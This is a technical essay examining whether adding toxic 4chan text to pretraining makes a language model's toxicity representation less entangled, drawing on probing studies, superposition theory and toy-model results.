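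The difference in topic is more worrying. Papasavva and colleagues grouped the words in the posts into topics and found politics, racism and misogyny throughout. Their name-recognition software found a nationality or a religious or political group in 12.5% of posts. ToxiGen's statements are all about minority groups, so a model trained on a lot of 4chan has seen much more text about ToxiGen's subject matter. It might represent both the hateful and the benign statements better without having learned anything about toxicity itself.

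The model could also have learned to recognize 4chan. When a model is trained on two very different sources, identifying the source of a text helps it predict the next token, so it may develop a direction that distinguishes them. Hateful claims about minorities would then score as more 4chan-like than benign ones, and a probe could use that score. The probe would do well on ToxiGen but might fail on abuse that sounds nothing like 4chan, such as a condescending office email.

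Papasavva and colleagues' dataset includes a Perspective score for every post with text, which makes a good control possible. Researchers could train one model on C4 plus high-scoring posts and another on C4 plus the same number of tokens from low-scoring posts. Both models would train for the same length, and the two sets of posts would be much closer in register and topic than 4chan is to C4. If both models gained equally over C4 alone, familiarity with the forum would explain the gain better than toxicity would.

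A clear advantage for the high-scoring posts would be strong evidence for premise 1. A result without one would be harder to interpret, because Perspective misses coded insults and the low-scoring posts would contain many of them. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with toxic text from another source, such as the web pages that C4's word list excluded, to rule out that the direction represents 4chan text rather than toxicity.

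### The words nearest the toxicity direction

Li and colleagues also looked at which words the toxicity direction is associated with. They trained new probes on the residual stream using the Jigsaw comments, took the direction from the most accurate layer of each model, and compared it with the unembedding vector of each token in the vocabulary. The model scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's unembedding vector with the final state of the residual stream. The tokens closest to the toxicity direction are therefore roughly the ones the model would become more likely to write if its activation moved in that direction.

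About 6 of the 50 closest tokens were toxic in the model trained on C4 alone, compared with about 11 in the model also trained on 4chan data. Li and colleagues print both lists but don't mark which tokens they counted as toxic. The first list has "fool" and "hate", but also "WorldCat" and "lava". The second has "stupid", "worst" and "mock", along with "helm" and "nearby". Both contain many word fragments.

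The difference between 6 and 11 toxic tokens is weak evidence, because randomly dividing the 17 tokens between two lists of 50 would produce a split at least this uneven almost three times in ten. The count also depends on which tokens are judged toxic. The second list includes "Jew" and "Jews", which are not toxic words. They may be there because the forum's users write about Jews so often and with such hostility. Papasavva and colleagues found the word "Jews" in nearly a million posts.

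If those two tokens are among the 11, part of the apparent improvement is an association between toxicity and a religious group. More toxic data should reduce this kind of overlap with benign features if premises 2 and 3 are right. The clean model also has this problem, since "Gay" is on its list.

Neither list is as clear as the one from Lee and colleagues' probe on GPT-2, where the closest words were obscenities. This may be partly because GPT-2 was trained on web pages that had not been filtered with C4's word list. Lee and colleagues also took their direction from the last layer, where comparing it with unembedding vectors makes the most sense. If the most accurate layers in the Olmo models were in the middle, later layers may transform the direction before it affects word choice, and the lists would then understate what both models represent.

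### Frequency and linear structure in factual recall

Li and colleagues varied the data for a single concept. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared many concepts without changing the data. Each concept was a factual relation, such as a country's largest city or the instrument a musician plays.

To complete "Miles Davis plays the", a model has to get from its activation for Miles Davis at some middle layer, s, to the final activation from which it predicts "trumpet", o. The layers in between perform a complicated nonlinear computation. For some relations, however, one matrix W and one vector b approximate the result well for nearly every subject:

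o ≈ Ws + b.

Merullo and colleagues estimated W and b from eight examples of each relation. W is the average of the model's Jacobians, the matrices of derivatives that describe how o changes when s changes slightly. They rescaled W because this average tends to be too small.

They then tested whether they could use the approximation to control the model. Inverting it gives the change in s that should switch the model's answer from "trumpet" to "guitar". The relation's causality score is the proportion of such edits that produce the new answer, and a relation that scores above 0.9 counts as almost perfectly linear. This test is more demanding than probe accuracy because editing the activation has to change the model's output.

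Merullo and colleagues measured exposure by searching the 2 trillion tokens of Olmo's training data for about 10,000 names and other terms. They counted how often each subject appeared in the same training sequence as its object. Causality correlated more strongly with this count (r = 0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59), so how often the two appear together seems to matter more than how often either one appears.

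Relations became consistently linear above an average of about 1,000 co-occurrences per pair in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J (an older open model with 6 billion parameters) and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, the point in training at which a relation reached the threshold made little difference. Larger models may need fewer examples, although Merullo and colleagues warn that three models are too few to conclude this.

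OLMo-7B could name a star's constellation 84% of the time when given five examples, but the causality score for this relation was only 44%. Stars and their constellations appeared together just 21 times on average, which is below the threshold. So a model can know something fairly well without storing it in this linear form. Premise 1 suggests the same about toxicity in a model that has rarely seen it.

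The relationship is strong enough that a regression on the linearity scores and the model's output probabilities could estimate how often an object such as "The Beatles" occurred in the training data. About 70% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, a clear improvement on estimates from the model's accuracy and output probabilities alone.

Merullo and colleagues say they cannot conclude that frequency causes linearity, because retraining models with altered frequencies would have cost too much. The two could also be correlated because the relations that people write about most are the easiest to represent. Li and colleagues did vary frequency in training, but only for one concept and with probes on two models.

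Facts may also be a poor stand-in for toxicity. The correlation fell to 0.42 for eight commonsense relations, such as the one between a fruit and its skin colour. Merullo and colleagues suspect that inaccurate counts explain the drop, since a model can learn what a historian does from many passages that never contain the phrase "researching history". Toxicity is even harder to count, because counting how often two words appear together would not measure it. The linear structure also differs, since a toxicity probe draws one boundary between two classes, while W has to map each subject to its own answer.

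Implicit hate is probably the kind of toxicity most like factual knowledge, because a demeaning stereotype links a group to a trait. A model trained on many examples of that link will recognize allusions to it more easily, and 4chan repeats such links constantly. Recognizing an ordinary insult doesn't require this knowledge, since "idiot" is rude whoever the target is.

If the thresholds apply to toxicity, adding 4chan data should have a modest effect. At C4's average document length, 20.1 billion tokens is about 47 million documents. Suppose that one in a thousand contains a demeaning remark about some group. The clean model's training data would then include 47,000 such remarks, more than ten times OLMo-1B's threshold for a single pair. But the remarks would be spread over many groups and stereotypes, so many individual links between a group and a stereotype would still fall below the threshold.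 The clean model would therefore already represent general hostility quite well, and the 4chan data would mostly add the rarer stereotypes, which would be consistent with a gain of about one point.

The thresholds are also absolute numbers of examples, so the share of toxic text needed to reach them should fall as training gets longer. Li and colleagues stopped training well before 41 billion tokens, the earliest point at which Merullo and colleagues examined Olmo. A toxic share that gives too few examples in 20 billion tokens would give 100 times as many in 2 trillion. The benefit of adding 4chan data might therefore be much smaller, or absent, in a model trained at commercial scale.

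### What happens when developers filter out a whole subject

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) later tested separability after filtering, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text, after filtering out either whole medical documents or only the medical tokens.

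Filtering out medical tokens made the largest model so bad at predicting medical text that an unfiltered model could have matched it with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Yet linear probes on the filtered models could still tell medical tokens from non-medical ones almost as well as probes on unfiltered models could, and the gap closed as the models got larger. If separability generally depended on exposure, filtering should have made the probes much worse.

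Rathi and Radford trained probes on the smallest models to make a finer distinction, between papers on neurology and papers on infectious disease. The probes did substantially worse on the models trained on filtered tokens than on the unfiltered model.

They suggest that a filtered model may separate medical text from the rest because medical words are unfamiliar to it. Unfamiliarity is enough to distinguish medicine from everything else, but not one branch of medicine from another. They don't think this contradicts Li and colleagues, because toxic text consists mostly of words the model has seen in harmless contexts, so the model cannot recognize it by unfamiliar vocabulary.

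Exposure to toxic text seems likely to help with ToxiGen, where toxic and benign statements mention the same groups in similar language. Separating them requires a distinction within one subject, like the one between neurology and infectious disease. Exposure may be less necessary for detecting swearwords and slurs. C4 was filtered with a word list, so these words should be about as unfamiliar to a model trained only on C4 as "catheter" is to a model trained on data with medical text removed. A probe could use that unfamiliarity to detect swearing even if the model had seen hardly any.

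If this is correct, adding 4chan data should improve probes on ToxiGen much more than probes on the Jigsaw comments, where the abuse is more explicit. Li and colleagues trained Jigsaw probes on both models to make their word lists, but reported only the words. Comparing the accuracies of those probes would be an easy first check.

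## Why superposition predicts that rare features overlap with others

Toxic training data may make toxicity easier to separate because of how a model stores its features. Li and colleagues propose, as premise 2, that a model stores features it rarely sees in directions shared with other features. A space of M dimensions has room for only M perpendicular directions, so in superposition some directions have to overlap. Results from small trained networks mostly support the idea that rare features get less room. However, a network may drop a very rare feature altogether, and Li and colleagues' measure of entanglement can fall while other features' directions move closer to that of the measured feature.

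### A network that compresses a list of features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data, so that they knew every feature in advance. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature has the value 0 (absent) with probability S, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a vector h with only m dimensions, and then tries to reconstruct it:

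h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the vector that feature i adds to h when its value is 1, so it gives the feature's direction. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and b contains one adjustable constant, or bias, for each feature. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by importance:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

The importance Iᵢ is a fixed weight for how much errors on feature i matter. In a language model, the counterpart would be how much the feature helps predict the next token.

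Writing out the reconstruction of one feature shows where overlap comes in:

x′ᵢ = ReLU( |Wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ ).

The first term is the feature's own signal. The sum is interference, the false signal from other features whose directions overlap with Wᵢ.

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)².

Elhage and colleagues call the first part feature benefit, because it shrinks as the network stores more features with vectors of length 1. The second part is interference between features. In this linear network, the benefit of an extra feature never outweighs its interference, so the best solution puts the m most important features on perpendicular axes and ignores the rest.

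The ReLU changes this. For inputs that contain a single feature with the value 1, the loss becomes

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ)².

Interference now causes error only when Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ is positive. If two directions point away from each other, the false signal is negative and the ReLU removes it. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference, but it weakens true signals.

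The filtering works less well when several features are present at once, because one feature can cancel part of another's signal. But sparse features rarely coincide. If each of five features appears independently in 5% of inputs, 90% of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with two on-or-off features in one dimension. One feature has the direction +1 and the other −1. If each appears with probability p, the network makes a mistake only when both appear and cancel out, so the expected squared error is 2p². A network that stores one feature and ignores the other has an expected error of p. For p = 0.05, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

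Elhage and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they trained networks with two dimensions and five features of unequal importance. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones and did not store the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. When they were absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon.

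### Making one feature rarer

Premise 2 is about one rare feature among more common ones. Elhage and colleagues tested this case by starting with five equally important features that each appeared in 5% of inputs. In two dimensions, these form a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. The researchers then varied how often one feature appeared. The other four moved away from it when it appeared more often and closer to it when it appeared less often. If toxicity in C4 behaves like the rare feature, this experiment is a small example of premise 2.

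The best arrangement changed abruptly once the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, appearing in about 2% of inputs. The network with the lowest loss then did not store the feature, and its vector had length zero. The other four features formed two pairs of opposite vectors, with the pairs at right angles to each other.

The jump makes sense in terms of the loss. Ignoring the fifth feature adds about 1/3 to the loss each time it appears (the average of x² for a value between 0 and 1), so the total added loss shrinks as the feature gets rarer. Storing it forces the other four out of their pairs and into a pentagon. There, each common feature produces a false signal in its neighbours of 0.31 times its own value (the cosine of 72 degrees), which the biases only partly remove. The loss from these false signals depends mainly on how often the common features appear, so it barely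 shrinks as the fifth gets rarer. Below some frequency, storing the fifth feature adds more loss than it removes.

Pairs of opposites have no such threshold. In Shi and colleagues' example, making one feature rarer reduces the loss from sharing in the same proportion as the loss from leaving the feature out, so the feature remains worth storing however rare it is. Whether a network drops a rare feature therefore depends on what that feature would have to share with.

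A model trained on little toxic text could therefore have a toxicity direction that overlaps with others, or no toxicity direction at all. More toxic text might help in either case, by moving an existing direction away from its neighbours or by creating a new one. Li and colleagues discuss only the first possibility.

Probes can't easily distinguish an entangled feature from a missing one, because a probe returns a direction even if the model has no such feature. If a model has no feature for demeaning stereotypes, the best linear boundary will combine features that tend to accompany them, such as an angry tone or a mention of a minority group. The probe's direction will then overlap heavily with those features and look like an entangled toxicity direction.

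Chance may also affect which features a model stores. Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the best one, because training often got stuck in the wrong arrangement. Developers usually train a large model only once, so it could lack a rare feature that would have been worth storing.

### Many features of unequal frequency

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out a similar pattern for any number of features, using a network that squares its activations instead of applying a ReLU. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

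Cᵢ = |Wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes j = i. Capacity is 1 for a feature perpendicular to all others and 2/5 for each feature in a regular pentagon. The capacities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions.

At the lowest loss, the most important features each have a full dimension, those of middling importance share dimensions, and the least important have none. The width of this middle band depends on the features' kurtosis k, which is higher for sparser features. If λ is the importance above which a feature has its own dimension, the network does not represent features whose importance is below 2λ/(k − 1). With a kurtosis of 21, for example, features with importance between 0.1λ and λ share dimensions, and a feature at 0.5λ has a capacity of 0.44. With a kurtosis of 3 or less, no features share dimensions.

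Scherlis and colleagues made all features equally sparse and varied only their importance. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) instead varied the features' frequencies, which followed a power law, as word frequencies do. They trained networks like those of Elhage and colleagues to represent 1,000 features in 10 to 100 dimensions.

Whether the networks stored the rare features depended on the training settings. With weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, the networks stored only the most common features. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with a term that pulls every feature's vector towards length 1, the networks stored nearly all the features. The roughly m²/2 most common features then had small overlaps, close to the theoretical minimum. The rarer ones had shorter vectors and overlapped more.

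This is probably the best support for premise 2 from toy models, since many features share limited space and the rare ones do end up more crowded. But with the same data, rare features were left out under one setting and overlapped with others under another. Liu and colleagues conclude that real language models resemble the networks that store nearly all features. They base this on the unembedding matrices of four model families, treating each token as a feature. Toxicity isn't a token, so their evidence doesn't establish that a model trained on filtered text stores it.

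Real text also has correlated features, and overlap between these can be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress records of which of 10,000 words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia text. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, and another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder. Neither decoder did as well on the remaining words, which make up more than half of the vocabulary and are presumably the rarer ones.

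The network could hardly recover some fairly rare words, such as "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, when each was the only word in the input. It recovered them fairly well in real passages, where related words helped. A model trained on C4 may similarly recognize some kinds of abuse mainly from the surrounding words.

### The largest overlap

Capacity takes all of a feature's overlaps into account, while entanglement, written Eᵢ for feature i, depends only on the largest. With vᵢ as the unit vector along the feature's direction,

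Eᵢ = max_{j≠i} |vᵢ · vⱼ|.

Li and colleagues take the absolute value of the cosine because two features that point in exactly opposite directions are not independent. Replacing one of them with its antonym would change the cosine from −1 to 1 without changing the model. Taking the absolute value makes sense for steering, since pushing one feature down would push its opposite up.

This measure of entanglement fits the theory of superposition less well. In Elhage and colleagues' networks, overlapping features interfere least when they point in opposite directions. Such a pair has an entanglement of 1, the highest possible value, but almost no interference if the features are sparse. This arrangement is common in their networks and appears over a wide range of sparsity levels.

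The pentagon shows how much the absolute value matters. Every feature in a regular pentagon has an entanglement of 0.81, which comes from the two features farthest from it, 144 degrees away. Suppose one feature becomes rarer and the other four spread out towards the square they will form without it. Its neighbours move from 72 degrees away towards 45, so its largest positive cosine rises from 0.31 towards 0.71, as we would expect from premise 2. But the far features move from 144 degrees towards 135, so its largest absolute cosine falls from 0.81 towards 0.71. By Li and colleagues' definition, the rare feature therefore becomes less entangled even though its neighbours move closer, while the common features become more entangled, going from 0.81 towards 1.

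Two dimensions are an extreme case, and in a wider space a feature need not have another almost opposite to it. Still, if entanglement is the largest absolute cosine, premise 2 doesn't follow from the theory alone. The evidence for it has to come from Li and colleagues' experiment.

### How low entanglement can go

When there are more features than dimensions, they can't all have low entanglement. For N unit vectors in M dimensions, the Welch bound is

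max_{i≠j} |vᵢ · vⱼ| ≥ √( (N − M) / ((N − 1)M) ).

Shi and colleagues give a short proof that starts with the N × N matrix of dot products between all pairs of vectors. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues add up to N, and at most M of them are nonzero. The squared entries of the matrix have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues. This sum is at least N²/M, its value when M eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. The diagonal entries contribute N, so the squares of the N(N − 1) off-diagonal entries add up to at least N(N − M)/M. The average of these squares is therefore at least (N − M)/((N − 1)M), and the largest is at least as big as the average.

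The toy transformer that Li and colleagues trained has 12 features and 4 dimensions, so the bound is √(8/44) = 0.43.

Li and colleagues infer that the average entanglement of all features has the same lower bound. This doesn't follow from the Welch bound alone, because a single pair of strongly overlapping features would be enough to satisfy it. The conclusion is true, however, and the proof above needs only one more step. The cosine |vᵢ · vⱼ| cannot exceed either Eᵢ or Eⱼ, so its square is at most EᵢEⱼ. The products EᵢEⱼ must therefore add up to at least N(N − M)/M. For a given average entanglement Ē, their sum is largest when all features are equally entangled, and it is then N(N − 1)Ē². Hence

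Ē ≥ √( (N − M) / ((N − 1)M) ).

However, 12 features in 4 dimensions cannot all have entanglements of 0.43 or less. That would require all pairs to have the same absolute cosine, which Liu and colleagues note is possible only for N ≤ M(M + 1)/2, or at most 10 vectors in 4 dimensions. According to *On the rigidity of geometric and spectral properties of Grassmannian frames* (2016), a stricter limit, the orthoplex bound, applies above that number. *The core of a Grassmannian frame* (2022) gives this bound as 1/√M, so the largest overlap in the toy example must be at least 0.5. Twelve directions can achieve 0.5, for example all the vectors with two coordinates of ±1/√2 and two of zero, counting each vector and its opposite as one.

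These limits don't determine which features overlap. One of the 12 features could have its own dimension, and so an entanglement of 0, if the other 11 shared the remaining three. The lowest possible average entanglement for those 11 would then rise to 0.52. Premise 2 is that training gives the extra room to features that appear often.

### Li and colleagues' toy transformer

To test this, Li and colleagues trained four-layer transformers with a residual stream of only four dimensions. The training data came from three cyclic Markov chains, which each step through the same four tokens in a different order. A chain can start at any of the four tokens, so each chain produces four distinct sequences. Li and colleagues count each sequence as a feature, for a total of 12. They generated less data from one chain than from the other two, varied the size of the gap, and trained ten networks with different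 random seeds on each mix.

When the under-sampled chain supplied little data, its features were more entangled than the others. As it supplied more, their entanglement fell towards the other features' average of about 0.8. Entanglement can't exceed 1, so the gap from that average was at most about 0.2.

This result supports premise 2 on the measure the argument uses. Because it comes from ten seeds, it is also less likely to be due to chance than the Olmo-1B probe comparison. It is less clear that a lack of room caused the effect.

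The entanglement of 0.8 is surprisingly high. Twelve random directions in four dimensions would average about 0.84, so even the well-sampled features were hardly more spread out than random directions. If training arranged the features to limit interference, we'd expect something closer to 0.5.

The task may be part of the reason. To predict the next token, a network needs to know the current token and which chain it is in, but not where in the cycle the sequence began. Li and colleagues trained probes for each combination of feature and last token, then averaged over the four tokens to get the feature's direction. This should remove most of the information about the current token. What remains might be nearly the same for all four sequences from one chain, however much room the network has.

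*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incidental interference, where unrelated features share dimensions to save space, from structural interference, where features share dimensions because they are related, like the days of the week. Premise 2 is about incidental interference, but overlap between sequences from the same chain could well be structural. Reporting the overlaps within and between chains separately would help to show which kind changed.

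A network may represent a rare feature poorly because it lacks room for the feature or because it has seen too few examples of it. Elhage and colleagues could generate as much data as they needed, so their rare feature lost room because it was rarer than the others. In the toy transformer, a chain with little data also gives the network fewer examples, so the chain's directions might be poor simply because the network hasn't finished learning them.

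The distinction between a feature's relative frequency and its number of examples matters because training for longer on the same mix increases only the number of examples. The thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found for factual relations are absolute numbers of examples, which fits a shortage of examples better than low relative frequency.

A simple test would be to repeat the experiment with a residual stream of 12 or more dimensions. Every feature could then have its own direction, so if the under-sampled chain still had more entangled features, a shortage of dimensions would not explain it. Li and colleagues say the relation between the number of features, the size of the space and the fall in entanglement is under-explored.

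### From twelve sequences to toxicity

Li and colleagues apply the toy result to a real model by analogy. Toxic text is rare in C4, like the under-sampled chain in the toy model, so the direction for toxicity may overlap with those of more common concepts. Elhage and colleagues were more cautious about their own toy models and thought it very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

The biggest difference is that a language model's residual stream has a thousand dimensions or more, though nobody knows how many features it stores. As the number of features grows without limit, the Welch bound approaches 1/√M, where M is the number of dimensions. This is 0.03 for the 1,024 dimensions that Li and colleagues give for Olmo-1B, and 0.02 for the 2,048 of the published model. Even random directions would be fairly well separated. In 1,024 dimensions, 50,000 of them would have an average entanglement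 of about 0.14, and a million about 0.16.

Liu and colleagues found that the mean squared overlap between token directions falls roughly as 1/M across models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. This suggests that overlaps in large models are typically far smaller than in a four-dimensional space. Random directions would give the same result, so it doesn't show that training has arranged the tokens carefully. It also doesn't show whether rare tokens overlap more than common ones, because the mean covers all tokens.

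In Liu and colleagues' toy networks, crowding mostly affected features outside the M²/2 most common, where M is the number of dimensions. If the same rule held for a language model with 1,024 dimensions, about half a million features could be spread almost evenly. General hostility is surely among the half-million most useful features of web text, even after filtering, but a stereotype about one small group might not be.

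Small overlaps can still add up. Suppose 100 features are present at once, each with the value 1, and each has a cosine of either 0.03 or -0.03 with the toxicity direction, with the sign chosen at random. Their combined false signal would typically be about 0.3 in size, but entanglement, as the largest single overlap, would still be 0.03. In a related theoretical result, Shi and colleagues report that for one fixed linear decoder to recover every feature accurately, the number of dimensions has to grow almost with the square of the number of features present at once. So crowding in a language model could consist of many small overlaps, which Li and colleagues' measure would miss.

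Toxicity is also much broader than the features in the toy model. A sequence from a Markov chain is either present or absent, whereas toxicity includes insults, threats, slurs and stereotypes, which differ in frequency. Premise 2 should apply to each of these separately. A model trained on C4 could have a direction for contempt that overlaps little with other features, a direction for threats that overlaps with many, and no direction for certain slurs, because C4's word list filters out pages that contain them. The entanglement of a single probe direction would then depend on how the probe weights these kinds of toxicity.

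Frequency isn't the only factor, because in Elhage and colleagues' loss a rare feature can avoid overlapping with others if it is important enough. An abusive tone often lasts for many sentences and affects word choice throughout, so recognizing it may help a language model more than its frequency would suggest. In the toy transformer, sequences differ in importance only because some occur more often than others.

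Measuring overlaps in the Olmo models themselves would test premise 2 more directly. Researchers wouldn't need to find every feature. They could choose some benign features likely to overlap with toxicity, such as mentions of a religion, mentions of sexual orientation and informal language. In all twelve models, they could then compute the cosine between each feature's difference of means and the one for toxicity. If the cosines shrank steadily as the share of 4chan data rose, that would be much better evidence than the toy transformer can provide. But the cosines might grow instead, because 4chan's users so often mention minorities in order to abuse them.

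## Why a separable concept can still be entangled

Li and colleagues measured entanglement in the toy transformer but only probe accuracy in Olmo-1B, and Premise 3 links the two models. They concluded that the toy findings generalize to models of that size, which follows only if better separation is good evidence of less overlap. Less overlap makes a concept easier to separate, but so do other changes, and the correlations in 4chan text could raise both separability and overlap.

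### Perfect separation with overlapping directions

Suppose activations have two dimensions and texts have two possible features. Toxicity adds t = (1, 0) to the activation. A benign feature, such as a mention of a religion, adds b = (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is 0.8, so toxicity is heavily entangled. Each feature is present or absent independently of the other. A probe with the normal w = (0.6, −0.8) then gives these scores:

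| Text | Activation | Score w · x |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Religion only | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 |
| Toxic only | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| Toxic and religion | (1.8, 0.6) | 0.6 |

Any threshold between 0 and 0.6 separates toxic from non-toxic texts perfectly. The probe succeeds because w is perpendicular to b, so mentioning a religion doesn't change the score. But w lies 53 degrees away from t, the toxicity direction. Subtracting t from an activation to steer the model would also reduce the component along b by 0.8.

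In d dimensions, a probe can cancel up to d − 1 benign features exactly in the same way, provided that t is not a linear combination of them. When more than d − 1 benign features vary in the data, some interference usually remains in the score.

The difference of means doesn't tilt away from t in this way. In the example, b is equally common in both classes, so it cancels and leaves exactly t.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared difference-of-means and logistic regression vectors for true and false statements in LLaMA-2-13B. They fitted the vectors to statements about cities and scaled each one so that adding it should turn the average false statement into the average true one. They then tested the vectors on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, measuring how far the model's answer moved from "false" to "true". The difference of means produced 77% of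 the full change and logistic regression only 13%, although the two classified the test statements about equally well. In LLaMA-2-70B the gap almost vanished (58% and 55%), so the tilt doesn't always weaken the vector's effect this much.

Li and colleagues used probe weights as feature directions in the toy transformer. With only two features, this happens to give the right entanglement. In the example, the best probe for the religion feature has the normal (0, 1), whose cosine with w is −0.8, so the absolute value is again 0.8. Comparing w with b itself would give 0. With three or more features, even the overlap between two probe normals can differ from the overlap between the feature directions they represent.

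### How much overlap changes probe accuracy

Overlap between t and b shrinks the gap between the two classes along w. The gap is 0.6 in the example, and it would be 1 if t and b were perpendicular. In general, a probe that cancels b keeps a fraction √(1 − c²) of the gap, where c is the cosine between t and b. A smaller gap lowers accuracy when activations are noisy. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction, a gap of 0.6 gives a d′ of 3 and an accuracy of 93%, while a gap of 1 gives a d′ of 5 and an accuracy of 99.4%.

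So if nothing else changes, less overlap makes probes more accurate. But if training on more toxic text also doubles the length of t, toxicity moves the activation twice as far, and d′ rises from 3 to 6 with the cosine still at 0.8. If the cosine also rises to 0.9, d′ is 4.4 and the accuracy is 98.5%, so the model is both easier to probe and more entangled than before. Adding 4chan data could plausibly lengthen t, because a strong toxicity signal is more useful to a model that often has to predict abuse.

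The formula also roughly shows what Li and colleagues' result would require. For an attention head whose probe is 70% accurate, their average gain of 0.9 percentage points corresponds to a rise in d′ of about 5%. If reduced overlap alone caused that rise, an overlap of about 0.3 with one benign feature would have to disappear. This is possible in a head with 64 or 128 dimensions, where even random directions overlap a good deal. But a 5% longer toxicity vector or 5% less noise would have the same effect on accuracy.

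Experiments on small networks confirm that geometry can change while decoding stays perfect. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) trained networks from which a linear decoder could recover two known variables with no measurable error. The two variables explained 99% of the variance in the network's activations when training used weight decay, but only 78% without it. An untrained network was almost as easy to decode, though the variables explained only about 20% of its variance. These figures measure how much of the activation variance the concepts account for, not how much the concepts overlap, so they illustrate premise 3 by analogy but don't test it.

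Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained probes on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Each probe was accurate on its own concept and at chance on the others, so the concepts looked completely independent. They also trained sparse autoencoders, networks that decompose activations into a large set of rarely active features, and most of the features predicted only one concept.

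Mueller and colleagues then amplified the feature that best matched each concept and used probes on the last layer to see what else changed. They divided the effect on the intended concept by the total effect on the others. The average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder, so the unintended changes typically added up to more than the intended one. Some of the unintended changes may come from later layers, where initially separate concepts can influence each other. Even so, the fact that probes can separate concepts doesn't show that the concepts can be controlled independently.

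### Overlap from correlated data

So far, mentions of a religion were as common in toxic texts as in others. Real abuse is not spread so evenly. Suppose now that a model stores the two features perpendicularly, with t = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), but that b is present in 80% of toxic texts and 20% of non-toxic ones. The average toxic activation is (1, 0.8) and the average non-toxic one is (0, 0.2), so the difference of means is

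Δμ = (1, 0.6).

This vector's cosine with b is 0.6/√1.36 ≈ 0.51, so anyone who mistook it for the toxicity direction would report substantial entanglement in a model that has none.

A trained probe does better than the difference of means here. Without noise, the first coordinate alone separates the classes, so t works as the probe's normal. If activations vary by 0.2 in every direction, the formula w = Σ⁻¹Δμ gives a normal whose cosine with b is 0.12. The cosine rises to 0.34 if they vary by 0.5, because a weaker toxicity signal makes correlated features more useful to the probe. The difference of means therefore misidentifies the toxicity direction when features are correlated in the labelled texts, whereas the probe's normal does so when the feature directions overlap.

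In extreme cases, a probe may detect only the correlate. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that probes distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy, but that task format explained all of this accuracy.

Researchers can fix this in the labelled texts by making b equally common in both classes. Correlations in the pretraining data are harder to fix, since they can affect the directions the model learns for its features.

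### When overlap is useful

In their theory of superposition, Elhage and colleagues treat interference mostly as noise that a network should keep small. Prieto and colleagues found that it can help when features are correlated. Their network compresses and reconstructs records of which words appear in a passage. Its reconstruction of "Christmas" includes false signals from every other word whose direction overlaps with that of "Christmas". If "December" overlaps positively, its false signal arrives mostly in passages that also contain "Christmas". When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed it at about 0.2 instead of 1. In real passages containing the word, interference improved the reconstruction 81% of the time. In passages that contained "December" but not "Christmas", a negative bias and the ReLU removed most of the false signal.

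This sort of overlap also lets a network use smaller weights. To store 10,000 words separately and filter out the interference, a network needs vectors of about length 1, whose squared lengths add up to about 10,000. If a network with 800 dimensions instead projects the words onto the 800 main patterns of co-occurrence, the squared lengths add up to only 800. Prieto and colleagues found that related words clustered more strongly when they used weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

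A linear decoder could read words even when their directions were not perpendicular. It reconstructed the names of the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were perpendicular. A linear decoder could also read the 522 most frequent words, which count as superposed under Prieto and colleagues' definition, which requires each word to overlap with at least one other. Similarly, a toxicity probe on Olmo-1B could do very well even if the toxicity direction partly aligned with the direction for mentions of minorities.

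Words that the network reconstructed badly also ended up near related words. Prieto and colleagues suggest that the network places such a word using the patterns the word shares with its neighbours, before the network has the capacity to represent the word itself. A model trained only on C4 might likewise place a rare stereotype close to other statements about the same group.

Adding 4chan data could therefore reduce some overlaps and increase others. Toxicity would become more common, so by premise 2 it should get more room and overlap less with unrelated features such as chemistry or sport. But the added data would also include more text in which toxicity and minority groups occur together, which would favour overlap between those two.

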